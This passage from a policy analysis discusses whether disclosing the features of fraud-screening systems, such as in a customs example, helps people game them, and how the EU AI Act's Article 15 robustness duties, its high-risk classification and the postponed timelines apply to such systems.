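Secrecy also makes it harder for people to challenge a decision. EU legislators acknowledge in *Recital 59* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) that suspects may struggle to get meaningful information about how a system works, and so to contest its results in court. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems contribute to decisions that seriously affect them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but other laws can restrict this right.

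An explanation can also help an attacker. If an office tells an importer that the free port contributed to an inspection, the importer learns from one letter what might otherwise take ten test shipments to discover. But an explanation doesn't necessarily make a system easier to beat. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue that people can game a disclosed rule in only a narrow range of situations. They consider how closely a feature is tied to what the decision-maker wants to know, how easily people can change it, and whether changing it leads to a wrong decision.

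Their questions give different answers for the three features in the customs example.

| Feature | Link with fraud | How an importer could change it | Would the change hide a fraud? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared price less than half the usual price | Close | Declare the normal price | No, the importer would pay the duty |
| Route through the free port | Loose | Use another route | Yes |
| First year of trading | Loose | Wait, or buy an older company | Yes |

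The office can safely disclose that it looks for unusually low prices, and this may even encourage honest declarations. It has more reason to hide that it looks for use of the free port if another route is cheap. But an honest importer with good reasons to use that port would most want to know about this feature, because it could lead to repeated inspections. The office could compromise by giving its full reasons to a court or an independent reviewer, who can check them without publishing them.

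Cofone and Strandburg's argument is legal and conceptual, not experimental. The results from Kenya suggest that disclosing a rule can still do harm when people can easily change the features it uses, even if it uses only three.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* will legally require developers of high-risk systems in the European Union to design them to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. If a system keeps learning while in use, developers must eliminate or minimize the risk of feedback loops, in which biased results shape the data it learns from later. They must also protect the system against outsiders who exploit its weaknesses, including, where appropriate, through measures against poisoning and inputs designed to make the model fail.

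The duty on feedback loops relates to the fourth premise, and the duty on attacks relates mainly to the third. Article 15 doesn't require random checks or any other particular method, and it covers feedback loops and attacks in separate paragraphs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly discusses feedback loops as a cause of non-adversarial change in a model's data. But feedback loops and attacks can combine, as in the example of the two ports, where smugglers exploit a loop created by the office's inspections. A developer who tested for each problem separately could miss such an attack.

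Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk systems, and many of the systems in the argument are not in that category. The table combines the categories in Annex III of the Act with *Recital 59* and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

| Use of the system | Classification |
|---|---|
| Deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits | High-risk |
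| Scoring a person's creditworthiness | High-risk |
| Detecting financial fraud | Excluded from the credit category |
| Scoring only companies for credit | Not high-risk |
| Assessing the risk posed by a person entering the EU | High-risk |
| Administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities | Not high-risk as law enforcement |

The law firm William Fry notes in *high risk ai in financial services* that the exception for financial fraud has no equivalent for life and health insurance. An AI system that prices such insurance remains high-risk even if it can also help detect fraud, unless the fraud detector is really a separate system with its own purpose.

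Most risk-ranking systems pass their top cases to a person, but under the European Commission's draft, human review doesn't take a system out of the high-risk group either. A developer can claim an exemption if the system does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people.

Article 15 will therefore cover many systems that decide on loans and benefits, but not most of the systems that screen payments, tax returns and cargo for fraud. Banks have a strong reason to protect their fraud detectors anyway, because they bear many of the losses. A customs office that never learns about most of the frauds it misses has less reason to protect its system.

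The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of the rules for the systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws start on 2 August 2028. Systems already in use when their rules start have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

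The regulation also lets organisations use sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to check for bias, including in systems whose outputs affect their later inputs. These checks could help organisations find feedback loops, but the regulation doesn't require them for systems that aren't high-risk.

A private lender that starts using a credit model before December 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 15 for years. The wording doesn't make clear whether retraining the model on new outcomes would count as a significant change in its design. If retraining doesn't count, the lender can keep tuning the model without having to meet the rule on feedback loops. If it does, the lender has a reason to leave the model unchanged, which would give attackers more time to learn it.
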